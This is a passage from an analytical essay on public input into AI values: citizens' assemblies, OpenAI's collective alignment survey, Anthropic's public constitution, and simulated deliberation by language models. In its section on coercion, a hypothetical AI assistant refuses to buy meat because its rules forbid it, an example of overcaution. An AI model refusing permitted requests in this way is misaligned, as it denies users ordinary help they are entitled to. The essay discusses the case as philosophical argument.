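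The effects are modest, though. An assembly whose advice parliament or the voters followed raised acceptance by about a fifth of the standard deviation of individual ratings, which was about 2.6 points. Germann and colleagues left out people who got what they wanted because earlier research had found that winners tend to accept a decision however it is made. So whether people like the result still matters a great deal. Assemblies also raised acceptance mainly among people who distrusted politicians.

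A referendum raised both ratings by more than an assembly did. People may care more about having a vote themselves than about whether others like them have studied the question. It made no clear difference whether parliament or the voters overturned an assembly's recommendation, although Germann and colleagues had expected people to resent politicians more for doing so.

Some researchers found no sign that ignoring an assembly leaves people less satisfied than if it had never met. But a 2023 study by Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere found that it can, so a government that expects to refuse most of an assembly's proposals takes a risk by convening one.

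A second Irish experiment tested how much people care about who is in the room. In 2025, Germann, in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, gave 1,308 people a similar story about the same weekly payment. This time parliament always decided, and any assembly always recommended what parliament then did. These are the gains compared with a decision by parliament alone, on a scale where 0.17 is about 60% of a standard deviation:

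| Assembly in the story | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Closely mirrors the population | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 5 points too many graduates | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 20 points too many graduates | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 5 points too many people who began on the other side | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 20 points too many people who began on the other side | −0.01 | −0.01 |

A bias of only five percentage points removed about half the benefit or more, and a large bias towards the other side removed all of it. Assemblies of 100 people often miss their targets by five points, partly because so many of those invited decline. Bias in members' opinions on the subject reduced the benefit most, and organisers rarely try to balance those opinions.

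Germann notes that the Irish assembly of 2016 to 2018 had too many middle-class and highly educated members, but that the media seldom discussed this. The assembly's good reputation may therefore depend partly on people not knowing about this bias, whereas readers in the experiment learned its exact size. Both experiments also concerned imaginary decisions about a weekly payment, and people might react more strongly to a real decision about abortion or the climate.

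### Why should anyone defer to strangers?

Surveys can measure whether people accept an assembly's decisions, but not whether they should. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that people shouldn't have to accept them, because binding decisions would require everyone outside the assembly to defer blindly to its members.

Supporters of such assemblies usually give two reasons to trust them: the members resemble the public, and they know more than the public because they have studied and discussed the question. Lafont points out, much as French did about British Columbia, that the second reason undermines the first. If the members' decisions were binding, everyone else would have to live under an opinion they don't share, for reasons they haven't considered.

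Someone outside the assembly can't know whether they would have changed their mind too. In Ireland, about a third of the members did not support abortion without restriction, even after hearing the same evidence as the rest. An opponent of abortion who wasn't invited can't tell which group they would have joined. Knowing that some members were the same age or from the same county doesn't help, because both groups probably included such people. A voter can at least choose a political party that shares their values and vote against it later.

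The same objection applies to long-distance extrapolation, which would also bind people to conclusions they can't check for themselves.

Lafont would keep assemblies and let them advise, challenge existing laws and start public debates, so that they influence decisions by persuading people. Ireland's abortion assembly fits this fairly well, because more than two million people voted after it gave its advice.

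The political theorist Hélène Landemore wants to give assemblies chosen by lot much more power. Part of her reply, in *Open Democracy* (2020), is that every form of representation involves deference. Few voters read the laws their parliament passes, and those who voted for the losing party must obey people they tried to keep out of office. Lafont thinks elections still give voters some control, because politicians who want to be re-elected must keep justifying what they do. An assembly breaks up after its last meeting, so voters can't punish its members for a bad decision.

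Landemore also argues that a lottery is more equal than an election, which favours people with money, confidence and connections. A lottery gives everybody the same chance of holding power, but for a 99-member assembly drawn from Ireland's 3.4 million voters, that chance is about 1 in 34,000. Even a new assembly every year for fifty years would include only about one voter in 700. Landemore wants many assemblies, which would improve these odds, but most people would still spend most of their lives outside them.

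Her most persuasive suggestion is to keep the process open to everyone outside the assembly. Assemblies would work in public, and citizens could propose laws or force a referendum on a law they disliked. People would then defer to an assembly only as long as they were willing to. This largely answers Lafont, but it does so by giving up the finality of the assembly's decision, which is what Lafont objected to.

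Mark Warren and John Gastil argued in 2015 that trust in an assembly need not be blind. Somebody with no time to study abortion law can still ask whether the members had anything to gain, whether they heard both sides and how far they agreed. These questions are much easier, and the answers give people a sensible reason to take an assembly's advice seriously. Outsiders can't check everything, though. Anyone could watch the Irish assembly's public sessions online, including the one in January 2018, but viewers could not have told that one recruiter had found seven of the members through friends and family.

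## Public input with a company veto: OpenAI's survey on model behaviour

OpenAI asked about 1,000 people how its AI models should behave. In August 2025 it reported that it had adopted some of the changes their answers suggested and deferred or refused others. Unlike Macron, it had not promised to pass their proposals on "without filter".

The changes were to the Model Spec, the public document in which OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI says its Collective Alignment team grew out of a grant programme for experiments in democratic input. In February 2025, the company said that early findings from pilot studies, also with around 1,000 people, had already led to some edits.

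### What the participants did

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the main survey. Participants lived in 19 countries, and about a third lived in the United States. They had to read English but could write in their own language. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the ideal reply. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking. AI models wrote all four answers, three of which were meant to represent different opinions about how to respond.

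OpenAI gave the Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same answers by the company's rules. It did not ask the participants to read the Spec themselves. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time, and most often on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

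If OpenAI compared the answers two at a time, as it did in a later study, a random ranking would agree with participants about half the time, so 80% is good but less impressive than it sounds. The ranker was also trained on human preference data, as OpenAI acknowledges, and might have produced similar rankings without any Spec. Running it with no Spec, or with another company's rules, would have helped show how much of the agreement came from OpenAI's text.

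### From a disagreement to a draft rule

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into changes to the Spec. One was an automated loop, in which a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and drafted new wording. The ranker then ranked the answers again using the draft, and the loop kept drafts that brought the ranker's results closer to the participants' rankings.

Suppose most people prefer a blunt dismissal of astrology to a polite summary of opinions, but the ranker puts the summary first. The loop might draft a rule that the AI should state plainly when evidence contradicts a belief. That would correct the ranking, but the rule might also cover religious beliefs, which weren't part of the prompt. A draft can also pass because of how one model interprets it, and OpenAI warns that a different model could give different results.

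In the other method, a researcher read the participants' answers and drafted a change. A model then judged whether people's written reasons supported it, contradicted it or didn't address it. For one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would want the AI to pick up on an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated loop had missed. But a researcher can't read the answers of a million people.

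With either method, the only sure way to find out whether people want a rule is to show it to them. OpenAI says this but did not show participants the final proposals. It probably could have, because 685 of them came back for a later study.

### Who held which power

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by OpenAI's researchers, lists the twelve parts of the Spec that the prompts were meant to cover, including rules on fairness, empathy, erotica and political manipulation. The chain of command, which puts OpenAI's instructions above those of developers and users, is not among them, so nobody was asked about the company's authority.

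| Step | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Which subjects to ask about | OpenAI |
| Which four answers to offer | OpenAI, using AI models |
| Which answers were better, and why | The participants |
| What the Spec implied | GPT-5 Thinking |
| What change to propose | A researcher or a reasoning model |
| Whether to adopt, reword, defer or refuse it | OpenAI's researchers and internal reviewers |

The participants supplied evidence but, unlike OpenAI, could not inspect, veto or amend a proposal. OpenAI's researchers kept rewriting the drafts during the internal review. Whenever the reviewers refused a change, the old text stayed in force, which also favoured the company because OpenAI had written it.

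OpenAI published the participants' answers for anyone to download, so outsiders can look for strong public preferences that never became proposals. This provides a check on the company, but only after it has made its decision.

### What OpenAI adopted and refused

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) gives the wording of one adopted change. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience under the same condition, and adds that the politician, party or subject makes no difference. OpenAI treated this as a clarification, its term for cases where participants wanted something the Spec's principles already supported but the wording left unclear.

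The company turned down two proposals that would have gone further:

- Many participants wanted the AI to write political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI refused because of the risk that somebody would use it to target individuals on a large scale.

- A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this fitted its earlier intentions, but deferred it until it had done more research and built proper safeguards.

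LLMBase reports the same change and the same two decisions. In these cases, OpenAI accepted public input that clarified its existing policy but did not act on input that called for a different policy. It had announced this tendency, saying that it was less likely to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy in response to the survey.

Both refusals left OpenAI with stricter rules than the participants wanted. OpenAI doesn't seem to have put profit first, since erotica would presumably have attracted paying customers. But avoiding a scandal also protects a company's income, so either caution or self-interest could explain the refusals.

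OpenAI began its report by stating that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. It listed legitimacy as a limitation of its work because people find automated steps harder to understand, so a process with many of them "may not offer enough legitimacy". That is true, but automation is probably the smaller problem, because OpenAI would still have picked the questions and made the final decision if researchers had done every step by hand.

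### What followed

In January 2026, Hitzig and colleagues published a way to record why people prefer an answer. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. Language models then removed unclear, contradictory and irrelevant entries, which left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

The researchers then needed another value-aggregation procedure to combine the ratings. In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that sixteen people rate at 5 on average gets 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one participant writes and rates at 10, and that no other participant sees, also gets 10. Adding up the ratings instead would give the first criterion 80 and the second 10. Hitzig and colleagues say their formula isn't necessarily the best.

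A shorter version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. One prompt was a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some criteria required the answer to avoid moral commentary unless the user asked for it, while others required it to discuss the harm to women. The short list requires a neutral tone and a mention of gender equality. That is a sensible compromise, but someone reading only the short list would not know that people had disagreed. Hitzig and colleagues accept that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

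To test the criteria, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. The scores correctly predicted which of two answers a given person preferred a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They matched the group's combined ranking on about 75% of comparisons. A method can therefore predict a group's combined ranking fairly well but its individual members' preferences poorly.

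OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains how the company changes the Spec. Any employee can propose a change, and dozens of people have contributed text. A broad group from different departments gives final approval. The public can send feedback, which OpenAI says has led to many changes, but nobody outside the company takes part in approval.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October, announced a version built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026),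 in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new Spec with the old one and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. He regretted that OpenAI had removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, which it had classed as style guidance.

Under the new Spec, the model should also consider what a user might want after more thought, but should not treat its prediction as the user's decision. For example, it could tell Fred that the diamond is in box B and then let him choose. OpenAI's survey did not meet this standard, because the company predicted from people's rankings which rules they would want and never asked them to confirm its predictions.

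OpenAI is now asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). This time people have a text to criticise, which is an improvement on 2025, but OpenAI remains free to ignore what they say.

### Anthropic's public constitution of 2023

Two years before OpenAI's survey, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to let members of the public write rules for an AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) explains that they ran the experiment because language models tended to reflect the values of a limited part of society, and researchers had no well-defined way to collect other people's values.

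About 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, sex, income and region, used an online platform called Polis to write short statements about how an AI should behave and to vote on one another's statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The organisers removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant, repetitive or technically infeasible. They then favoured statements with support in both opinion groups that Polis had found. Polis in effect multiplies the share of each group that agrees, which gives a minority group something close to a veto. If 90% of one group and 40% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A statement that 65% of each group supports scores 0.42 and ranks higher. If the first group contained 80% of the participants, a simple count would reverse this order, because 80% of all participants would support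 the first statement and 65% the second.

The organisers merged similar statements and reworded them as principles suitable for training. About half of the ideas in this public constitution overlapped with those in the one Anthropic had written for its model Claude. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless, but the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in nine social categories.

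These participants had much more control over the wording than OpenAI's did, because they proposed rules and voted on them directly. Anthropic still decided what to do with the result. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, about respecting disability rights, to Claude's constitution. The good test results show that public input need not make a model worse, so they don't explain why the company used so little of it.

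### Who wrote Claude's constitution of 2026?

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes it as a crucial part of training that directly shapes the model's behaviour. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, led the writing. Joe Carlsmith, who also works there, says he helped (Carlsmith (2026), *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*). Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* credits many other people "at Anthropic and beyond", as well as several Claude models. The company also asked outside experts for comments.

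Anthropic calls Claude's constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude, and it can revise the text without anyone else's consent. The essay *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One* objects to this. It wrongly describes the constitution as one person's work, but it is right that Anthropic could change the text tomorrow. The essay's author, who worked for the blockchain project Arbitrum, points out that changing Arbitrum's constitution takes 37 days and a vote of its members.

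A formal amendment procedure would at least give people time to object. But the same essay reports that only about 10% of Arbitrum's members voted, and that one large spending proposal passed because its supporters owned enough voting tokens. The result might be similar if heavy users of an AI could vote on its constitution in proportion to what they paid.

Anthropic still consults its users. Nearly 81,000 of them described their hopes and fears about AI in a study it published in March 2026, but taking part gave them no vote on the constitution. The company uses such research to improve its models, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*.

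Other companies face the same questions. Constantin notes that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance exists for writing such documents.

### Would the public choose better?

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, distinguish two kinds of argument for letting the people affected by an AI decide its values. Instrumental arguments are that this would lead to better results, while non-instrumental arguments are that excluding them is wrong whatever the results.

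One instrumental argument for public input is that people know what is good for them better than experts do. OpenAI's employees might easily overlook what a user in Kenya needs from a conversation about family duties. But people sometimes choose against their own interests, so anyone making this argument has to show that experts would do worse.

Another argument relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of picking the right answer, a majority vote of three people is right 65% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the vote of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Voters who read the same news are not independent, though weaker versions of the theorem allow for some dependence. Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem could also support using a panel of experts. The theorem also assumes that there is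 a right answer, but much of the case for asking the public is that nobody is sure there is one.

Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that adding up preferences does not lead to good values. People say they want accurate, honest answers, but when they rate answers they tend to reward agreement and flattery. Kazeev and Phan would train every AI to be as competent as possible while meeting fixed standards of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and would allow different values only once those standards are met.

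This is a serious problem for any survey that asks people to rank answers, including OpenAI's. Anthropic's method is less exposed to it, because people who vote on the rule "the AI should be honest" aren't looking at a flattering answer. The floor would not have settled OpenAI's two hardest cases, erotica and tailored political messages, because both can be legal and honest. Somebody still has to decide whether to allow them.

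### Is it wrong for a company to decide alone?

The most promising non-instrumental argument, according to Steingrüber and Baum, concerns coercion. Their example is an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because its rules forbid it. The argument needs four premises:

1. The people who write an AI's rules can coerce its users through them.

2. Such coercion is unjustified, because nobody can be certain that the rules are morally correct.

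3. A democratic procedure can justify it.

4. Rule by experts cannot avoid or justify it.

The first premise depends on whether users have an alternative. Someone who can buy the meat in a shop, or switch to another assistant, is no more coerced than a customer of a vegan supermarket. People who dislike OpenAI's rules can currently use another company's chatbot. The premise would be much stronger if one assistant became the standard way to shop or if every company adopted the same rules.

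The second premise may undermine itself, because anyone too uncertain to defend the AI's rules may also be too uncertain to claim that coercion is wrong. This probably doesn't defeat the premise, since most people are more confident that coercion needs a justification than they are about their views on eating meat.

Steingrüber and Baum challenge the third premise by pointing out that a democratic procedure has rules of its own, such as equal votes, which some people may reasonably reject. Everyone might also agree on so little that the company would have to fill in most of the rules itself.

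Experts could answer the fourth by keeping several differently aligned AIs available, so that nobody depends on one, or by justifying their rules with a method for acting under moral uncertainty, such as weighting each moral view by how likely it is to be true. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that buying meat is seriously wrong, with a value of −10, and an 80% chance that it is harmless and pleasant, with a value of 1. The expected value of buying meat is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 1 = −1.2, so the assistant refuses. A user who wants meat may find this no more acceptable than a refusal from someone who was certain.

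The argument is also mainly about users, although an AI's rules affect other people too. A voter who receives a manipulative message from a campaign can't protect themselves by switching chatbots. This supports OpenAI's decision to refuse tailored political content, but also suggests that people who never use the product should have a say in its rules.

### The case for company discretion

OpenAI's best reason for keeping a veto is that a survey can't reveal every risk. Participants compared possible answers to one prompt at a time and may not have considered wider effects on society. For example, a participant could sensibly rank a persuasive letter to one undecided voter first because it looks harmless, but a million such letters, each written for its reader, might distort an election. OpenAI's reviewers considered dangers of this kind.

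The company also knows what its models can do. A rule that allows an answer only if the user has good intentions is useless if the model can't reliably judge intentions. OpenAI's reviewers considered the models' abilities too, but most participants had no way of knowing what those abilities were.

Finally, the company is responsible for what it releases. OpenAI lists keeping its "license to operate" among the three goals of the Spec. If a chatbot sends erotica to a child, the parents may sue OpenAI, but nobody will sue the participants who voted to allow it. It seems unfair to hold a company liable for rules that others forced on it. But liability only gives a company a reason to avoid harms that lead to lawsuits, which leaves out harms that are legal or hard to trace.

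These are good reasons to let OpenAI block a dangerous rule, but weaker reasons for it to choose the questions, write the drafts and leave participants out of the final step. The company could have explained the risk of mass persuasion to them and asked them again. Some might have changed their minds, and OpenAI says future surveys should give people more context and more time to deliberate.

Steingrüber and Baum favour combining the two approaches, and mention letting experts veto particular considerations raised by the public. OpenAI's process resembles this, except that the experts work for the company whose product is affected. Like Oregon's commissioners, they can describe almost any decision as a correction. Outside evaluators with the kind of access METR has at Anthropic could check whether a veto is really based on a safety risk, even when the company can't publish the details.

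## Assemblies simulated by AI: Leike's proposal and its successors

OpenAI's participants judged about a thousand prompts, but a chatbot faces millions of questions that involve values, too many for any survey or assembly to discuss. In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023), the alignment researcher Jan Leike, who worked at OpenAI but was not speaking for the company, suggested having small groups of people deliberate on some of these questions. A language model would learn from the records and then simulate deliberation on the rest.

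### From recorded discussions to simulated ones

The proposal has four steps:

1. Staff collect chatbot conversations in which the right reply depends on values, such as politically sensitive topics and grey areas in the company's content policy. They leave out mathematical and factual questions.

2. The developer hires people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions, and records them. Each participant writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their opinions. AI assistants prepare a neutral briefing and answer factual questions, and the participants discuss the question and decide.

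3. The developer trains a language model on the records, so that, given a participant's background, it produces the kind of contributions that person made.

4. For a new question, copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate, and a rule combines their conclusions.

The last step needs a value-aggregation procedure. Leike considers ranked voting, quadratic voting, and letting the copies argue until they reach a compromise. In quadratic voting, people can cast extra votes on questions they care about, but n votes use n² credits. Real voters might get around this limit by secretly trading votes, which a developer can prevent in a simulation. The developer could also make the simulated people more willing to compromise than real ones, but they would then represent real people less faithfully.

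Leike puts the cost of a reasonably representative group at hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $300,000 per question, putting a million questions to such groups would cost $300 billion. He estimated in 2023 that an OpenAI model could simulate, for one dollar, a deliberation that would take people tens of hours. People could therefore write an AI's principles themselves and have the simulation apply them to individual cases. He wanted people to keep making the important decisions.

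Leike imagines a button beside each of ChatGPT's answers that users could press if they object to the answer. This would start a simulated deliberation that the user could read or join. If the simulated group disagreed with ChatGPT, the case could go to a human reviewer and then into training. Every user would gain a right of inspection, and the people who complained most would not get extra influence. The company's reviewers would still decide what to do.

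Because simulated deliberation is cheap, a developer could also repeat an assembly many times with different members or voting rules and see how often the answer changed. British Columbia and Ontario never ran this test on their assemblies. Leike recommends it, although a stable answer might reflect the model's tendencies more than the views of the people it imitates.

Leike presents the proposal as a step towards Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, because the model would learn how people think about values and apply this to questions they had never considered. But he wants the model to represent people as they are now. When people changed their minds, the developer would record new discussions and train the model again, so moral progress would be no faster than among humans. He would eventually like the simulated people to be smarter and better informed, but acknowledges that education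 tends to change people's values as well as their knowledge.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine simulates votes, but real people supply the opinions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

Groups of about five people wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model used each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings. The members then ranked the leading statements themselves, criticised the winner and ranked revised versions. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

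In 75 groups, a human mediator also wrote a statement, and members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were randomly chosen participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine would outperform professionals. In later experiments, members preferred the revised statements to the originals about two-thirds of the time. Groups became less divided, which did not happen when people read one another's opinions without a mediator.

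In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) credit most of the machine's success to the simulated election. They also note that the machine at first gave minority opinions roughly proportional weight, then more than that after processing the critiques. The same team had repeated its main findings with a demographically representative British sample, though this was not an independent replication.

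Critics have mostly questioned the machine's purpose. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that maximising agreement may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not think discussion should be organised to produce consensus. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued in a letter to *Science* that people may trust the machine because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method (MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* describes their argument). If participants thought the result was objective, their approval is weaker evidence that they accepted the procedure.

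The people whose votes the machine predicts see the winning statement minutes later and can reject it, an important safeguard that Leike's design lacks. In Leike's fourth step, nobody has written an opinion on the question, and usually nobody votes on the answer.

### Training on an assembly that never met

*Utility Engineering* (2025) describes a simulated citizens' assembly with no human participants. The researchers had found disturbing patterns in language models' preferences. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten Christian lives for the life of one atheist. They wanted to replace a model's preferences with those of a representative public.

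The team wrote 12,746 questions asking which of two outcomes was better. For each question, it drew six citizen profiles from US census data, with details such as age, occupation, income and state. A large Llama model answered once as each citizen, without discussion among the six. If four of them chose outcome A, for example, the team trained a smaller Llama model to choose A with probability 4/6. On questions kept out of training, the smaller model's agreement with the simulated majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias visibly decreased.

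The experiment shows that training can move a model's preferences towards a chosen target, but not that the target was right, because the team did not put the questions to real citizens. The team's own choices also shaped the assembly. It made each simulated citizen a Democrat or a Republican at random, regardless of the rest of the profile, so there were no independents. It also instructed Democrats not to assume far-left views and Republicans not to assume moderate ones. These instructions may have been meant to correct the model's caricatures, but they steered the assembly far more directly than anything critics found in British Columbia.

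An assembly of six is also very small. If 60% of the simulated population prefers outcome A, a random six will favour A 54% of the time, split evenly 28% of the time and favour the other outcome 18% of the time. Training on thousands of questions should average out some of this noise, but a larger assembly would have reduced it directly.

### Juries that developers can update

A model trained on one assembly's values may go out of date. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, imagines researchers building advanced AI in 1956 and aligning it with the values of the time. Freedman proposes a jury of small models, each fitted to one person's choices, that developers can keep replacing.

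In the demonstration, each juror is a list of six weights, for care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The juror scores an answer by multiplying each weight by how strongly the answer expresses that value, then adding up the results. If an answer rates 2 for authority, −1 for equality and 0 for everything else, a juror with weights of 1.2 for authority and −1 for equality gives it 2.4 + 1 = 3.4. A juror with weights of −0.4 for authority and 1.2 for equality gives it −0.8 − 1.2 = −2. The AI proposes several answers, the jurors rank them by score, and a voting rule picks the winner.

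Freedman invented jurors for the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries and asked juries of 30 about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. A jury from a single century usually chose the same answer under all four voting rules. A jury drawn from all three centuries did so on only one of the three questions. On gender equality, the mixed jury most often chose the sixteenth century's favourite answer under plurality voting and the twentieth century's under the Borda count. The twenty-first century's favourite was not the most frequent winner under any rule.

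These results show how much power belongs to whoever picks the jury and the voting rule. They are not evidence of what people in those centuries believed, because Freedman set the jurors' weights by hand. The jurors can choose only among the answers the AI proposes.

To keep up with changing values, a developer would recruit new jurors in each period and drop the oldest. If values move by at most δ per period and the jury contains people from the last ω periods, out-of-date members add at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to its error. With yearly recruitment and a five-year window, this is at most two years' worth of change. A shorter window reduces this error but leaves fewer jurors, who may by chance be less representative. Errors in estimating each juror's weights would add to the jury's total error.

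### What should a simulated citizen vote for?

A simulated citizen can act as a delegate, voting as the person it represents would vote today, or as a trustee, voting for what would serve that person's interests. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues compared these roles in *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), using four language models and 100 invented American voters.

In one version of the trustee role, the model estimated how well off a voter would be after a yes vote and after a no vote, in each of six five-year periods. Each option's value was the weighted sum of its six estimates, u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅, where a higher α (up to 1) gives the future more weight. Suppose "yes" is worth 30 in the first period and rises by 10 each period, while "no" starts at 60 and falls by 5. With α = 0.5, "no" wins by about 109 to 77. With α = 1, "yes" wins by 330 to 285.

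The team also recorded each model's default, meaning the vote it gave without any voter's profile. On policies that divide experts, trustees who gave heavy weight to the long term voted with the default more often than delegates did. For GPT-4o, the share rose from 63% to 83%. Across the models, the change depended greatly on the voter:

| Voter profiles | Delegate votes matching the default | Long-term trustee votes matching the default |
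|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Asking about long-term interests replaced many of the opinions predicted for Republicans and poorer voters with the model's default opinions. Trustees also agreed more with experts on subjects where experts mostly agree, such as vaccination. This may be a benefit, but the models' defaults matched the experts on all these subjects, so the trustees may just have moved towards the defaults again. Because the voters were invented, nobody could ask them whether they endorsed the votes cast in their interest.

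An extrapolation procedure run by a language model would face the same problem. The model's prediction of what Fred would want after more thought might mostly reflect what it recommends to everyone.

### Six models and two nuclear reactors

In 2017, a South Korean panel deliberated on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among members who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they had studied the question and 59.2% after a three-day session. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tried to reproduce this with six models from four companies.

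Each model simulated 498 citizens based on real respondents' survey records, which gave age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated citizens read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six. With every model, a majority ended up against resuming construction. Final support ranged from 31% to 49%.

All six models correctly stated the real panel's recommendation when the researchers asked for it directly. The researchers wondered whether the models' ability to recall it had affected the simulation, but when they gave the plant a fictional name, no model came more than two points closer to the real panel.

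The simulated citizens also changed their minds for the wrong reasons. In debates on environmental and family policy, they answered one another's arguments, and 35% to 50% of them switched sides. But for five of the six models, the groups' final positions were nearly the same when each participant saw only its own earlier contributions. In the reactor experiment, 81% to 93% switched sides when an opposing argument was labeled as their own, and fewer did when it was labeled as another participant's.

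Leike's method might do better, because Jang and colleagues did not train their models on recorded deliberations, and the real session had experts and moderators. But his plan to give the model long personal backgrounds looks less promising. On national survey questions, simulated citizens with only demographic details gave answers that differed from the public's by an average of 30 percentage points. Adding a life story did not help, as the average difference was then 31 points.

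*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar uniformity on a public website where AI agents deliberate for absent users. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same four words. Agents with longer profiles of their users did not write more distinctive opinions, but agents that first interviewed their users about the topic did. Only 33 opinions followed such an interview.

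### Can a model check a model?

A developer might ask a simulated assembly to inspect an AI's values and veto bad ones. If the AI and the assembly use the same kind of model, a mistake in its training can affect both. Suppose that, in the water example, the model has wrongly learned that farmers don't mind losing their crops. The AI recommends policy A, and the simulated farmers approve it because of the same mistake, so their approval is not an independent check. An extrapolated judge could fail in the same way.

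This objection is weaker when the assembly only has to report present opinions. Language models can predict views that differ from their defaults, since the Republican delegates voted against the default 81% of the time. A simulated assembly might therefore reveal that an AI is ignoring a common, well-documented opinion. It might also reveal a careless answer that the same model would not give after considering the arguments on both sides.

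The objection is much stronger when the assembly has to predict how people would change their minds. The trustees' votes then moved towards the models' defaults, and most of the Korean agents' changes of mind required no discussion. Using another company's model for the assembly may not help much, because models from four companies all ended on the wrong side of the reactor question.

Leike's remedy is to keep comparing the simulation with real groups, which he considers the most informative but most expensive test. Suppose a developer picks 20 questions at random, convenes a real assembly on each for $300,000, and finds that the simulation matches the assembly every time. After spending $6 million, the developer can be 95% confident only that the simulation is wrong on fewer than about 14% of questions, since a simulation wrong on 14% would still match all 20 assemblies about 5% of the time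 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 matches in a row and $90 million.

A mismatch would be hard to interpret, since two real assemblies might also disagree. The developer would need to put some questions to two real assemblies to learn how much disagreement is normal. Random checks are also poor at finding rare disasters and give little assurance about questions unlike those sampled. They are still worth doing, because even a few could have exposed a failure as large as the one over the reactors.

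The real assemblies must also be independent of the model. In Leike's plan, AI assistants brief the human participants, so a biased assistant could push the real and simulated groups in the same direction. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six language models. About 44% of those who discussed policy proposals with a model said this had changed their views. The average changes were correlated with those in four earlier deliberative polls, which suggests the influence was partly benign. Unlike in the polls, however, opinions did not become less polarised. Human experts could brief at least some of the real assemblies that serve as checks.

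### Approval from people nobody asked

Even a perfectly accurate simulation might not give a developer the right to act on its result. The argument is:

1. People consent by doing something, such as voting or signing a form.

2. A correct prediction that someone would consent is not something that person has done.

3. So approval by a simulated assembly is not anybody's consent.

A surgeon has to ask a conscious patient before operating, even when the patient is certain to say yes. Doctors rely on an unconscious patient's likely wishes because they can't ask. A developer can't ask everyone about millions of chatbot answers either, which is a reasonable defence of using simulations for minor questions. This defence doesn't cover the choice of an AI's basic values, which is important enough to justify asking people.

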